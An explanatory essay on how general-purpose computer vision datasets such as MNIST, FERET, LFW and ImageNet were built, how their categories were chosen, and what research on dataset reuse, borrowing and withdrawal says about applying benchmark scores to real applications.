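# Computer vision datasets built without a target application, and what they can say about real uses

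## How vision datasets are built, and what it means to build one without an application

Computer vision is the branch of computer science that extracts information from photographs and video. Its programs, which researchers call models, inspect goods in factories, support medical diagnoses, help to steer cars, and match faces for the police. Nearly all of them depend on datasets, which are collections of images, each with a label describing it that counts as the correct answer. Researchers built many of the most influential datasets without any of these uses in mind, to make progress on "object recognition" or "face analysis" in general. A hospital or a police force that is considering a model therefore has to ask how well a good score on such a dataset predicts the model's performance on its own images.

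### Images, labels and scores

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. Smits and Wevers (2022) explain in *The agency of computer vision models as optical instruments* that each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 255, and that a colour picture consists of three such grids, for red, green and blue. Until the early 2000s, programmers mostly wrote rules by hand for the pixel patterns a program should look for. Current models derive their rules from labelled examples. Given enough pictures labelled "cat", a training procedure adjusts the model until patterns associated with cats, such as pointy ears, make it more likely to answer "cat".

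The permitted answers form a fixed list of categories, also called classes. The images and their answers determine what a model can learn to do. For example, a model that estimates age from a face needs a dataset of faces labeled with ages. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) describe this relationship by saying that datasets "instantiate" tasks.

Dataset makers usually divide their images in two. The model learns from the training set, and researchers then measure it on a test set that it has not met before, since a model could do well on familiar images by memorising them. A metric turns its answers into a number. For a model f and n test images, the average error is

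error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, and ℓ the penalty for a mismatch between the label and the model's answer. In the simplest case ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the result is the share of mistakes. If the test images are a fresh random sample, this number estimates the error on further images from the same source. The uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of n, so a tenfold gain in precision takes a hundred times as many images.

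*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a research community has adopted as its shared way of comparing methods. The makers of a dataset can propose it as a benchmark, but it becomes one only if other researchers adopt it.

### Five steps, with handwritten digits as the example

Smits and Wevers studied the papers behind six widely cited datasets, among them PASCAL VOC, ImageNet and COCO, and found roughly the same five steps in each: choosing a task, choosing categories, collecting images, labelling them and evaluating models. The papers often present the steps as a sequence, although a decision at one step limits the options at the others. MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits, is small enough to show all five.

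In the MNIST task, a model must name the single handwritten digit shown in a small greyscale picture. Burges, Cortes and LeCun introduced the dataset in a paper on document recognition, but they released it as a convenient benchmark, according to *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021). The MNIST website recommended the dataset to people who wanted to try methods on real-world data without much preparation.

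The dataset has ten categories, the digits 0 to 9. A standard model trained on it can only choose among these, so it will return a digit even for a letter, a smudge or a crossed-out number. Somebody processing paper forms might well want an eleventh category, "not a digit".

**Images.** MNIST's images came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had taken its training digits from two thousand Census Bureau employees and its test digits from five hundred high school students. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups, made new training and test sets, and scaled and centred every digit. This made the benchmark tidier but removed the chance to see how a model trained on the employees' handwriting performs on the students', a kind of comparison an eventual user may need.

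Digits are easy to label because people can read essentially every image in MNIST. But a street photograph may contain a bus, a cyclist and a dog, so the dataset's makers have to decide whether one label is enough and, if so, which object it should name.

The usual version of MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and the metric is the share of test images classified correctly. LeCun kept a public list of results for several years. In February 1999 it showed an error rate of 12 per cent for a simple linear method and 0.7 per cent, or 70 mistakes, for the best entry. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that current methods reach about 99.87 per cent accuracy, or about 13 mistakes. Researchers consider the benchmark solved.

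It is less clear that they have solved digit reading. The US Postal Service had earlier released 9,298 digit images. Hardt and Recht report that these are a fair bit harder to classify than MNIST, and that people cannot recognise some of them. Both datasets have the same categories and the same task, at least as described in words.

### The task in words and the task in the data

*Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) provides terms for this gap. A task has an *intensional* definition, a description such as "name the digit in the picture", and usually also an *extensional* one, the set of examples in the dataset. The description of MNIST's task covers any handwritten digit, but the dataset contains only 70,000 pictures. Researchers train and score models on those pictures, then tend to report the result in the words of the description.

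Schlangen, a computational linguist, was writing about language, but one of his examples involves images. Suppose a dataset for describing pictures contains only pictures of giraffes, each with an accurate description. Someone who checks the labels against the task description, which Schlangen calls verifying, will find no errors. Validating the dataset means asking whether its examples represent the task well, and this one fails because it only covers describing giraffes. There are standard methods for verifying a dataset, but validating one remains largely a matter of argument.

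One partial test of a dataset is to withhold information that the task should require. After researchers published the first large dataset of questions about images, others found that models could perform competitively on it without the images, because the wording of the questions revealed so many of the answers. The task description was sound but the examples were flawed, and a later team built a more balanced version.

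Raji and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers often let the dataset define the task. An extreme case appears in *LAND* (2026), a review of datasets for neuromorphic vision, which uses sensors that record changes in brightness instead of whole frames. The review's criteria for a dataset include a clear, well-defined task and a comparable metric, but it accepts DVS09, which has no clearly defined task, because so many other publications have used it.

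How much the gap matters depends on why people care about the task. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) extend Schlangen's scheme to machine learning in general and give two reasons, which can overlap. The task may correspond directly to a use, such as transcribing recordings. It is then a suitable benchmark if it matches that use closely and the dataset represents what the system will encounter in service. Or the task may be meant to exercise a general ability. Its proponents then have to show that success depends on an ability that they can define apart from the task and that carries over to other tasks. This is much harder to show, and Schlangen found that researchers usually leave the argument implicit. General-purpose vision datasets mostly rely on this second justification.

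### Two senses of "decontextualised"

Critics use the word "decontextualised" in two senses. It can mean that the makers built a dataset without an application in mind, and so without considering particular users, places, cameras, decisions or consequences of error. Scheuerman and colleagues connect this with a preference in the field for universality, which means trying to cover the visual world at large, over contextuality, which means fitting a dataset to a specific task, location or audience.

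A dataset or a score can also be called decontextualised when its documentation leaves out the conditions under which the results hold, such as who or what is in the pictures and where, when and how they were taken. *VisualOverload* (2025), a benchmark of questions about densely filled scenes, has a datasheet, a standard form for documenting data. *VisualOverload* encourages users to apply the dataset to other tasks "as desired", and answers "No" to the form's question about whether anything in the composition, collection or labelling might affect future uses. It rules out harmful purposes such as surveillance, but this does not help someone who wants to know which legitimate uses the images can support.

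The two faults can occur separately. People who build a dataset with no application in mind can still document its images thoroughly, and a team with a specific application can publish only a percentage.

Neither fault is the same as bias or poor quality. A dataset is biased, in the sense used here, if it misrepresents the population it is meant to stand for. TIMIT, a speech dataset from the late 1980s, has 630 speakers, of whom 70 per cent are male and 578 are listed as White. Its documentation gives these figures along with the speakers' dialect regions, so the imbalance is well reported. MNIST is clean and legible but has no application. Some of the postal digits are unreadable, but they belong in the dataset because a sorting office has to deal with envelopes like that. Bias is harder to judge in a dataset with no stated population, since there is nothing definite to compare it with.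 Critics have to choose a population themselves, often that of the whole world.

### From narrow tests to general ones

Shared test data for pattern recognition go back at least to 1959, when Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs scanned letters and digits handwritten by 50 people so that they could compare recognition techniques before anyone built a machine. Highleyman mailed copies of the data on punch cards. Hardt and Recht estimate that he sent fewer than twenty.

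The practice took hold through speech and translation research, in large part because of money. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the IBM speech researcher, begins the story with John R. Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories. Pierce chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation, and in 1969 he published a letter accusing speech recognition researchers of trading on glamour and deceit. He wrote of a typical project, "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." When Charles Wayne started a new speech programme in 1986 at DARPA, the US military's research agency, he needed to answer this criticism, so he had all the funded groups work on a fixed task with the same data and the same automatic metric.

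This arrangement became known as the Common Task Framework. The statistician Donoho lists three ingredients: public training data with labels, a set of competitors, and a referee who scores each entry on test data the competitors cannot see. Some researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But according to Liberman, the method lowered the barrier to entry and gave funders proof of gradual progress, even in years without a product to show.

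Face recognition followed in 1993 with the Face Recognition Technology programme, FERET. The US Defense Department's counterdrug technology office sponsored the programme, whose stated goal was to assist security, intelligence and law enforcement personnel. NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)* recounts that many earlier papers had reported recognition rates above 95 per cent, usually on databases of fewer than 50 people, and that nobody could compare their results. FERET's organisers gathered 14,126 images of 1,199 people and kept the collection independent of the teams developing algorithms. In the final evaluation, in September 1996, each algorithm had to compare 3,323 images with 3,816 others, some 12.6 million pairs. The organisers reported separate results for pictures taken on the same day, on different days, more than a year apart and under different lighting, so an official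 could check how well the algorithms handled old photographs.

Even so, FERET's purpose was narrower than its range of images. The photographers still used the same physical setup in every session, so the images look far more like identity photographs than footage from a street camera. Even a dataset built for an application may cover only some of the conditions in which that application would run.

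Later vision benchmarks were less closely tied to a particular use. Raji and colleagues contrast FERET with the PASCAL VOC challenge (2005–2012) and the ImageNet challenge (2010–2017), which they regard as much further from grounded applications, with vaguer tasks. They think researchers came to treat results on these benchmarks as evidence of general visual ability. The contrast is slightly overstated, because Smits and Wevers found that ideas about practical applications did influence which categories the makers of such datasets chose. These ideas were loose, though, and no particular user had set them as requirements. Researchers still build datasets for general purposes. *Vision Generalist Model* (2025), a survey of models meant to handle many visual tasks at once, describes large new datasets made to train them.

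### Why researchers wanted general datasets

One motive for building shared datasets was to compare methods, since a method tested on different images from its rivals may score better only because its images were easier. David Aha started a widely used repository of machine learning datasets in 1987, while he was a doctoral student, because he wanted to measure his own algorithms against a rival family of methods and thought it ridiculous that the field had no such service.

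Donoho argues that the fields in which machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the Common Task Framework systematically, and that a winning entry is nearly ready for use because the competition has already tested it. His examples include machine translation, fingerprint recognition and the Netflix challenge, in which competitors predicted customers' film choices. These are specific tasks, and the Netflix data came from the customer records of the company that wanted the predictions. The examples strongly support the use of shared tests, but they give less support to general tests, where nobody has established that the test images resemble those of any particular user.

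Cost is a better argument for generality itself, because a general dataset spreads its cost over everyone who can make some use of it. FERET cost more than $6.5 million, including the research it sponsored, and few prospective users of a vision model could afford anything similar. Agriculture gives an idea of what happens when each use needs its own images. Heider, Gunreben and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of datasets for computer vision in agriculture*, found 45 high-quality datasets of pictures taken in fields, and describe large public ones as scarce. They attribute the scarcity partly to the variety of tasks, crops and environments and the difficulty of collecting the data, and partly to researchers' reluctance to publish their data.

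Researchers also hoped for methods that would work in many settings, and pre-training has partly fulfilled that hope. A developer first trains a model on a large general dataset, then uses the visual features it learned to sort images into other categories, such as kinds of crop damage. Hardt and Recht note that when real-world applications use the ImageNet challenge data, they often use it for pre-training. The developer still needs labelled images from the application itself to finish the training and to test whether the model works there.

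## What dataset papers say about purpose, and where datasets are reused

A developer considering a general dataset for pre-training or testing can look in the publication that introduced it to learn what its makers intended it for. Scheuerman and colleagues read 114 such publications, covering 113 computer vision datasets, to see which decisions the makers had explained and what they treated as good practice. Later researchers have cited the study as evidence that vision datasets are decontextualised, so its methods and the strength of its evidence matter.

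### A study of 113 datasets

The team listed 490 datasets in active use in computer vision research and sampled about a quarter of them. According to their codebook, *Genealogies of Data Content Analysis*, they included 14 publications because each had more than 4,000 citations. They drew the other 100 at random from three groups: 42 from datasets of faces, 22 from datasets of bodies and 36 from datasets of other things.

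They then coded the publications on 95 variables. Many had fixed answers, usually "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and covered whether the makers reported getting consent from the people in the pictures, whether they trained and paid their annotators, and whether the dataset was still available to download. For others, the team copied out passages, for example on why the makers had built the dataset or how it differed from earlier ones, and looked for recurring themes. They also logged approving words such as "quality", "clean" and "challenging", and noted whether the makers had defined them or assumed readers would know what they meant.

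Of the 114 publications, 97 (85 per cent) presented an algorithm as well as a dataset. Human annotators had labelled 63 of the datasets, but the makers reported demographic information about the annotators, such as age, gender or ethnicity, for only five of those.

### Four pairs of values

Scheuerman and colleagues inferred from this material four values that dataset makers tend to prioritize, and paired each with a value they think is neglected as a result.

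In one pair, model work is valued over data work. Model work is designing and improving algorithms, while data work is collecting, labelling, documenting and maintaining the images. The 97 publications that also present an algorithm are part of the evidence, since a paper that introduces both a dataset and a new method has less room to describe the dataset.

Dataset makers also prefer quick, cheap and automatic ways of gathering and labelling images, and give less time and care to the data itself and to the people who appear in the images or label them.

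Dataset makers who value impartiality over positionality (the idea that people's backgrounds affect how they see and classify things) treat images and labels as neutral facts. PASCAL VOC's makers, for example, called their images "unbiased". Makers with this view have little reason to report who the annotators were. An annotator's age or nationality probably matters little for telling a bus from a bicycle, but it could matter a good deal for judging whether a face is attractive, a label that later researchers added to some face datasets.

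Of these pairs, universality over contextuality bears most directly on applications. Scheuerman and colleagues' contextual example is a dataset from NOAA Fisheries, the US government agency responsible for sea life. Their contrasting example is Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of faces from Yahoo News articles. Its makers released it in 2007 as a benchmark for face verification, deciding whether two pictures show the same person. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021) that LFW's makers gave no intended use beyond studying face recognition. Most earlier face datasets contained laboratory photographs, and LFW's makers presented the variety of their real-world pictures as a strength.

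An agency that needs software for its own surveys knows which animals, places and cameras the software must handle, and can compare a dataset with them. No one can make this comparison for LFW until someone proposes a use for it. LFW contains people whom news photographers had reason to photograph, and that selection may or may not suit an airport or a bank.

Contextuality also has a drawback, since a dataset fitted to one agency's surveys may be of little use to anyone else. But makers can document a general dataset well, so the two values conflict mainly because time, money and space in a paper are limited. Scheuerman and colleagues end by recommending ways to give the neglected values more weight. They published at a conference on social computing, which has its own ideas of good practice. A computer vision researcher could accept all their counts and still rank the values differently.

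### Weak points in the evidence

The first author did most of the coding, and the team did not calculate inter-rater reliability, which measures how often people coding the same material independently agree. This omission hardly matters for a question such as whether a website still works, but it matters more for whether the dataset was a paper's main contribution. The codebook entry for that question reads "often this is not clear cut, we may make an implicit judgement". Many qualitative researchers consider such measures unsuitable for interpretive work, which aims for a well-argued reading of the texts. That is a reasonable defence of the four pairs of values, but a weaker defence of the counts.

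Some counts also depend on the coding rule. One codebook question is whether the dataset is the only thing a paper covers, and the answer is "no" even if the makers only ran existing methods on their new images. If the figure of 97 comes from this question, it includes some papers that offer no new algorithm, and running such tests is arguably part of presenting a dataset well. The figure for annotator demographics is more robust, because even if the coder had overlooked five more papers that report them, the total would be ten out of 63.

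A larger difficulty is that the team could only code what the makers had written down. Under the codebook's rules, volunteers who came to a studio and posed for the camera do not count as having consented unless the makers used the word "consent". The makers may well have asked for consent and not thought it worth mentioning, or they may have cut the mention to meet a page limit. So the study is good evidence of what the makers documented, but weaker evidence of what they cared about.

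Nearly two thirds of the randomly drawn publications concern faces or bodies, and the team deliberately added the most-cited publications, so the overall percentages may not hold for vision datasets in general. The median dataset dates from 2011, so at least half the sample predates the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a 2018 dataset for comparing how well face-analysis programs work on different groups of people. The same half predates *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposed the standard documentation form that VisualOverload's makers later filled in. Documentation may have improved since, although VisualOverload's brief answers about future uses suggest that using the form does not guarantee better documentation.

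The study also doesn't report the share of datasets whose makers stated no application, which would be the most useful number here. The codebook has a variable, "Domain(s) Intended", for the real-world uses that the makers imagined, separate from the task they intended and the task for which a later paper used the dataset. But neither the study nor the codebook gives totals for it. The team has released its data as the *Computer Vision Values Dataset* (2021), so other researchers could attempt the count. Until they do, the claim that most vision datasets lack an intended application rests on the team's reading of the texts.

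### Datasets borrowed for other tasks

Makers have limited control over a dataset once they release it. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how often researchers use datasets for tasks other than the original one. Two of its four authors, Denton and Hanna, had also worked on the study of the 113 datasets, so the two studies reflect some of the same outlook, but their methods are quite different.

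The data came from Papers With Code, a catalogue that links machine learning papers to datasets and tasks. Volunteers and an automatic search contributed entries. In June 2021 the catalogue held 4,384 datasets, linked to 60,647 papers. Koch and colleagues compared the task each dataset was designed for (its "origin task") with the task of each paper that used it (the "destination task"). ImageNet's makers, for example, introduced it for recognising and locating objects, but researchers now also use it to evaluate programs that generate images.

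Several of the most popular datasets, including MNIST, CelebA and ImageNet, had no origin task in the catalogue. Two of the authors therefore read the papers behind the 90 most-used datasets of this kind and assigned tasks where they could. The analysis of borrowing covered 960 datasets and 133 broad tasks, each with its own community of researchers. For every community the team calculated two proportions:

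adoption = papers using borrowed datasets / (papers using borrowed datasets + papers using the community's own)

creation = datasets made for the task / (datasets made for the task + datasets imported from other tasks)

The medians for each field follow. "Methodology" refers to general techniques, such as adapting a model trained on one kind of data to work on another kind.

| Field | Median adoption | Median creation |
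|---|---|---|
| All 133 tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |
| Methodology | 74.1% | 52.6% |

In the typical vision community, researchers had made slightly more than half of the datasets in use specifically for their task, but they mostly worked with the others. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49 per cent of papers evaluated models on datasets made for that task, and only one of the most popular datasets, a collection of faces called FFHQ, was made for it. A shortage of purpose-made datasets cannot fully explain the borrowing, since researchers use the existing ones less than the borrowed ones.

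Koch and colleagues attribute this partly to incentives. Other researchers easily recognise a good result on a familiar dataset, even where a more specific dataset would suit the problem better. They also mention practical reasons, such as the cost of large datasets and how few institutions can get medical records or self-driving car logs. They do not know why language researchers borrow so much less. Those communities tend to be larger, and text may be easier to obtain and label.

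The percentages depend on how finely one divides the tasks. When the team included all 269 broad tasks instead of the 133 largest, median adoption rose from 57.8 to 69.7 per cent. With all 1,025 tasks and subtasks it reached 100 per cent, largely because the typical subtask had so few papers. The catalogue also combines cases where researchers added new labels to old images to suit the new task with cases where they reused the dataset unchanged. Unchanged reuse calls for more caution, because nobody has adapted the labels to the new task, but the data do not show how common it is.

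Borrowing between tasks also does not reliably indicate borrowing between applications. Street scenes filmed from a car for detecting pedestrians could be reused for estimating distances. The task would change, but the application could still be driving. If a phone maker and then a police force use the same face verification dataset to choose software, the task stays the same, but the cameras, the people and the consequences of a mistake are different. The study would count the first case as borrowing and miss the second. Koch and colleagues note that sharing datasets has been central to progress in the field's methods. They do not call borrowing harmful, and they leave open how seriously the high rates of borrowing affect the validity of results.

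### A few datasets get most of the use

The same study measured how unevenly researchers in each community spread their work over the available datasets, whatever their origin. The measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here n is the number of datasets and xᵢ the number of times researchers used dataset i. The team multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The value is 0 if all datasets get equal use and 1 if a single one gets all of it. By 2020 the median for a task was 0.60. For example, five datasets used 5, 5, 10, 25 and 55 times would have a corrected coefficient of 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each community, the team estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. A different measure of evenness showed the same trend.

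Across the whole catalogue, datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use. Only eight datasets had more than 500 recorded uses, six of them image datasets: CelebA, KITTI, MNIST, Cityscapes, ImageNet and COCO. Another 3,760 datasets appeared in fewer than five papers each.

The catalogue was incomplete, so Koch and colleagues checked it against 46,774 papers from ten leading conferences. It contained 58.9 per cent of them, but these had received 89.3 per cent of the citations. The missing papers are therefore unlikely to have introduced many popular datasets, though the catalogue may have missed some of the datasets used in the papers it listed. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), which draws on the same catalogue, similarly reports that the top 5 per cent of vision datasets appeared in as many papers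 as all the rest together. Among vision datasets with first results in 2018, the equivalent share was 21 per cent, which suggests that the imbalance is partly due to older datasets having had longer to accumulate users.

When research concentrates on a few datasets, their makers and funders gain considerable influence over what counts as progress. Koch and colleagues identified eight leading face recognition datasets. Corporations, the US military or the Chinese government were the sole funders of four of these, which accounted for about a third of the use. This does not prove that the funders steered the research, which the team did not test. However, an organisation with specific applications in mind can pay for a dataset whose paper mentions none.

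More recent counts cover narrower fields, and their results differ. In neuromorphic vision, according to *LAND*, researchers cite about 14 existing datasets for each new one released, but most of the citations go to a small subset. By contrast, researchers working on geospatial foundation models (large models pre-trained on data about the Earth's surface, such as satellite images) spread their evaluations over many benchmarks. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) covers 152 papers and counts 401 different benchmarks, with an average of 2.6 evaluations per benchmark. More than a third of the papers with data on this point used none of the ten most popular benchmarks. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

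The Gini coefficient for this field is 0.51, not far below the 0.60 that Koch and colleagues found for the median task in 2020, but similar coefficients can reflect different patterns of use. A coefficient of this size can arise when nearly everyone uses the same two datasets, or when a few benchmarks are moderately popular and hundreds of others get one or two uses each. Geospatial researchers have plenty of choice but cannot easily tell which model is best, which is the problem shared benchmarks are meant to solve. This is a point in favour of concentration, but the shared benchmarks need not be general. Researchers working on crop mapping, for instance, could agree on a common test made for crop mapping.

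### Three datasets of people after their release

The catalogue figures measure how often researchers borrow datasets, but include little about what they do with them. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied the uses of three datasets, which they chose from a list of 54 containing images of faces or people. LFW was the most cited on the list. The other two, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, were the most cited of those whose creators had withdrawn them.

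In 2016, Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million pictures of "celebrities", many of them fairly ordinary citizens, for work on face recognition. Their paper gave no specific application, although they wrote that recognising celebrities "could be directly applied to a wide range of real scenarios". DukeMTMC, from the same year, consists of video footage from the Duke University campus, for testing systems that follow several people through a network of cameras. Its makers named "sports, security, or surveillance" as applications.

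Peng and colleagues listed the datasets' derivatives, meaning both datasets that reuse the original images or add labels to them and models pre-trained on them. They then searched for papers citing the originals or the more prominent derivatives, sampled 946 papers across the years of publication, and recorded which dataset each had used. One author coded the papers and could not identify the dataset in 42 cases, often because the researchers had named the original while describing one of its derivatives.

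According to Peng and colleagues, 21 of the 41 derivatives on the list made possible a new application that could raise its own ethical questions. For example, one derivative of LFW adds face masks to the pictures so that researchers can work on recognising people who are wearing them. Seven derivatives added new labels, such as gender, race or attractiveness. Others only removed errors from the original or cropped and aligned the faces. Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* mentions at least 20 new datasets that incorporate and extend LFW.

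A derived dataset can become more widely used than the original. To make DukeMTMC-ReID, researchers cut individual people out of the Duke footage, producing a benchmark for person re-identification, the task of finding the same person again in other pictures. As far as Peng and colleagues could determine, this process could be fully automated, at a fraction of the cost of filming and labelling new video. In the sampled papers from 2020, researchers used the Duke data 73 times, including DukeMTMC-ReID 63 times and the original only once. DukeMTMC's makers had been more open about applications than the makers of the other two datasets, but later researchers still used the data for a different task.

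Derivatives also made it hard to withdraw a dataset. MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were taken offline by their creators in April 2019, after an investigation drew attention to the lack of consent and to use by companies with ties to mass surveillance. All 73 uses of DukeMTMC in the 2020 sample were published after that, as were 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M. The sample covered about a fifth of the relevant papers, so the true total is probably several hundred. Some of these researchers may have started work before the withdrawal, and others may not have heard of it. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed its dataset "because the research challenge is over", which gave people with existing copies no reason to stop using them.

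Of the 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M, 26 were through pre-trained models, which developers can download without ever seeing the dataset's images, documentation or terms. The licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research, but of the 21 online repositories Peng and colleagues found offering models trained on it, only three had kept that restriction. ImageNet's terms also limit it to non-commercial research and education, but widely used programming tools such as Keras and PyTorch, whose licences permit commercial use, include models pre-trained on it. It is legally unclear whether a dataset's terms bind the users of a model trained on it. Peng and colleagues gathered from online discussions that many developers assume they do not, but describe this evidence as anecdotal.

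LFW's task stayed the same while its application changed. When the dataset appeared in 2007, programs did so poorly that nobody could have based a product on the results. As programs improved, companies began citing their LFW scores to customers. Peng and colleagues found four commercial systems advertised this way. One supplier described its product as "accurate (99.88%*)", with a note at the asterisk reading "Source: LFW".

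In 2019, twelve years after LFW's release, a disclaimer appeared on its website warning against using the dataset to conclude that an algorithm is suitable for any commercial purpose. LFW's makers had once emphasised its diversity, but the disclaimer listed gaps in its coverage of people, poses, lighting and image resolution. People now wanted to draw different conclusions from the images, although the images themselves had not changed since 2007. The disclaimer had no legal force because LFW had been released without a licence. *Datasheets for Datasets* includes a sample datasheet for LFW that also advises against high-stakes uses.

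The three histories are not typical, because Peng and colleagues chose famous datasets, two of which were already controversial. Their counts of derivatives and uses are minimums, because they had no systematic way to find every derivative. They also looked almost entirely at published research. Little is known about how often companies and public bodies use these datasets in working systems, or for what purposes.

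## How the object categories were chosen

A developer who downloads a ready-made object recognition model usually gets a list of categories that somebody else chose. The list limits the model's answers and determines which confusions count as mistakes when researchers score it. Smits and Wevers studied six object datasets whose makers described how they drew up their lists, some in a sentence and others over several paragraphs.

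### A dictionary, a web search and a competition

Fei-Fei, Fergus and Perona used the simplest method for Caltech 101, a dataset from 2004. They leafed through the Webster Collegiate Dictionary and picked entries that came with a drawing, as they explain in *Learning Generative Visual Models from Few Training Examples*. They wanted to test an algorithm that could learn a new category from a few pictures. Other researchers had mostly tested such methods on one or two categories, and never on more than six, so a method could look good just because it suited faces or motorbikes.

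The list had to be long and varied for this purpose, but the particular objects on it hardly mattered. They include a trilobite, a metronome, a pagoda and a yin-yang symbol. The algorithm considered one category at a time and only had to tell pictures of the object from assorted junk images. After a single example, its performance averaged 71 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The rule about drawings probably favoured objects with a distinctive shape, since dictionaries tend to illustrate those.

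*Caltech 256* (Griffin, Holub and Perona, 2007) more than doubled the number of categories and raised the minimum number of images in each from 31 to 80. According to Smits and Wevers, Griffin and his colleagues began with 304 categories and dropped 48 because they could not download enough good images. Smits and Wevers give the threshold as eight images, probably a slip, since the minimum in the finished dataset is 80.

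A "good" picture was one that showed a clear example of the object. *Caltech256 Image Dataset* reports that four people sorted 92,652 pictures from two search engines and kept 32.1 per cent of them. They rejected pictures that were confusing, cluttered or artistic, or in which something hid part of the object. An object was therefore more likely to stay on the list if the web had plenty of clear pictures of it. Things that people seldom photograph for their own sake, such as kerbs and drains, would have been less likely to stay. The final list included Cartman, a character from the television series *South Park*. Smits and Wevers can see no purpose for this category in computer vision and suspect that it was simply easy to fill.

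The organisers of the PASCAL VOC challenge, a yearly competition between recognition methods, added categories in stages. The first competition, in 2005, used existing annotated datasets and had four categories: car, motorbike, bicycle and person. The organisers added buses and five domestic animals in 2006, and another ten categories in 2007, including trains, birds, bottles and several kinds of furniture.

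*The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, gives mostly research reasons for the choice of categories. The organisers added cats and dogs partly because the two look alike, which made the task harder. Animals also lack parts as distinctive as a car's wheels. Chairs share a function rather than an appearance, and other objects often hide them. The organisers hoped such categories would draw researchers to problems that current methods handled badly.

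PASCAL's organisers found few sheep and buses in the pictures they had downloaded. Towards the end, they told their annotators to discard every picture that did not contain one of the rarer categories. Caltech 256's makers would instead have dropped a category that stayed too small. When PASCAL's list grew from 10 categories to 20, annotators made many more mistakes because they could not keep all the categories in mind. Everingham and colleagues expected a longer list to bring more disputes as well, for example over whether a vehicle is a van or a truck.

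### ImageNet's three lists

ImageNet drew its categories from WordNet, a database of English in which each entry, or synset, is a set of synonyms with a short definition. The entries form a hierarchy, so that "whippet" comes under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal". Its makers aimed to cover most English nouns with tens of millions of photographs that people had checked. By August 2014, the collection had 14,197,122 images for 21,841 synsets (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Some synsets still had very few images, either because the web had hardly any, as with "vespertilian bat", or because the concept is difficult to show in a photograph, as with "two-year-old horse".

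When researchers say that they trained a model on ImageNet, they often mean that they used only the categories that the organisers of the yearly ImageNet challenge chose, a much shorter list than the full dataset's. There are two such lists. The one for image classification separates many dog breeds, while the one for object detection has a single category for all dogs.

| List | Categories | How the makers chose them | Dogs |
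|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 21,841 | WordNet nouns for which they gathered images | "Dog" and many breeds |
| Challenge: classification | 1,000 | Random draw, manual filtering, later replacements | 120 breeds, no general "dog" |
| Challenge: detection | 200 | By hand, starting from the 1,000 | A single category, "dog" |

For the first challenge, in 2010, the organisers drew synsets at random and then removed obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they added the task of locating the object in the picture, and changed 321 categories. They dropped some, such as "New Zealand beach", because the boundaries in a picture were unclear. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with breeds of dog, to test whether models could distinguish very similar things. The list has not changed since. It leaves out nearly all of the full collection's 2,833 subcategories of "person".

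The advantage of drawing synsets at random is that results on the sample are a fair estimate of results on the rest. The filtering and replacements removed much of that advantage. Only 639 categories were on the list in all five challenges from 2010 to 2014.

The choice of categories also sets the weights in the final score. Since 2011 the test set has had 100 images for each of the 1,000 categories, so a model's overall accuracy is the plain average

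accuracy = (1/1000) × Σ aₖ

where aₖ is the share of correct answers in category k. The 120 breeds account for 12 per cent of it. A model that improves by ten percentage points on dog breeds and stays the same on everything else gains 1.2 points overall, even if its eventual users never photograph a dog. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, ask whether so many breeds capture human experience as a whole or the perspective of dog owners.

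In the detection task, which began in 2013, a model has to find every object on the list and draw a box around it. The organisers started with the 1,000 categories and removed those that usually filled more than half the picture, such as T-shirts, spiderwebs and manhole covers. They then removed others they felt were unsuitable, such as hay, barbershops and ponchos. They merged the remaining 494 into everyday categories, so all bird species became "bird". They reasoned that a developer who needed finer distinctions could run a second, specialised model on whatever the first one found.

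The same team therefore treated a beagle and a whippet as different answers in one task and as the same answer in another, often for the same photographs. Neither decision is wrong, but another task may need a different one. A city's road department might care a great deal about manhole covers, but the organisers left them out because they looked too large in the available pictures, a reason unrelated to how useful detecting them would be.

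### Categories that overlap

The organisers of the ImageNet challenge tried to prevent overlaps by requiring that no category stand above another in the WordNet hierarchy. Kisel and colleagues found that many categories still overlap. The 1,000 categories include "tusker" as well as the Indian elephant and the African elephant, which are both tuskers. They also include both "bathtub" and "tub", though a bathtub is a tub. The rule only covered links within WordNet, and two names can apply to the same object without being linked there.

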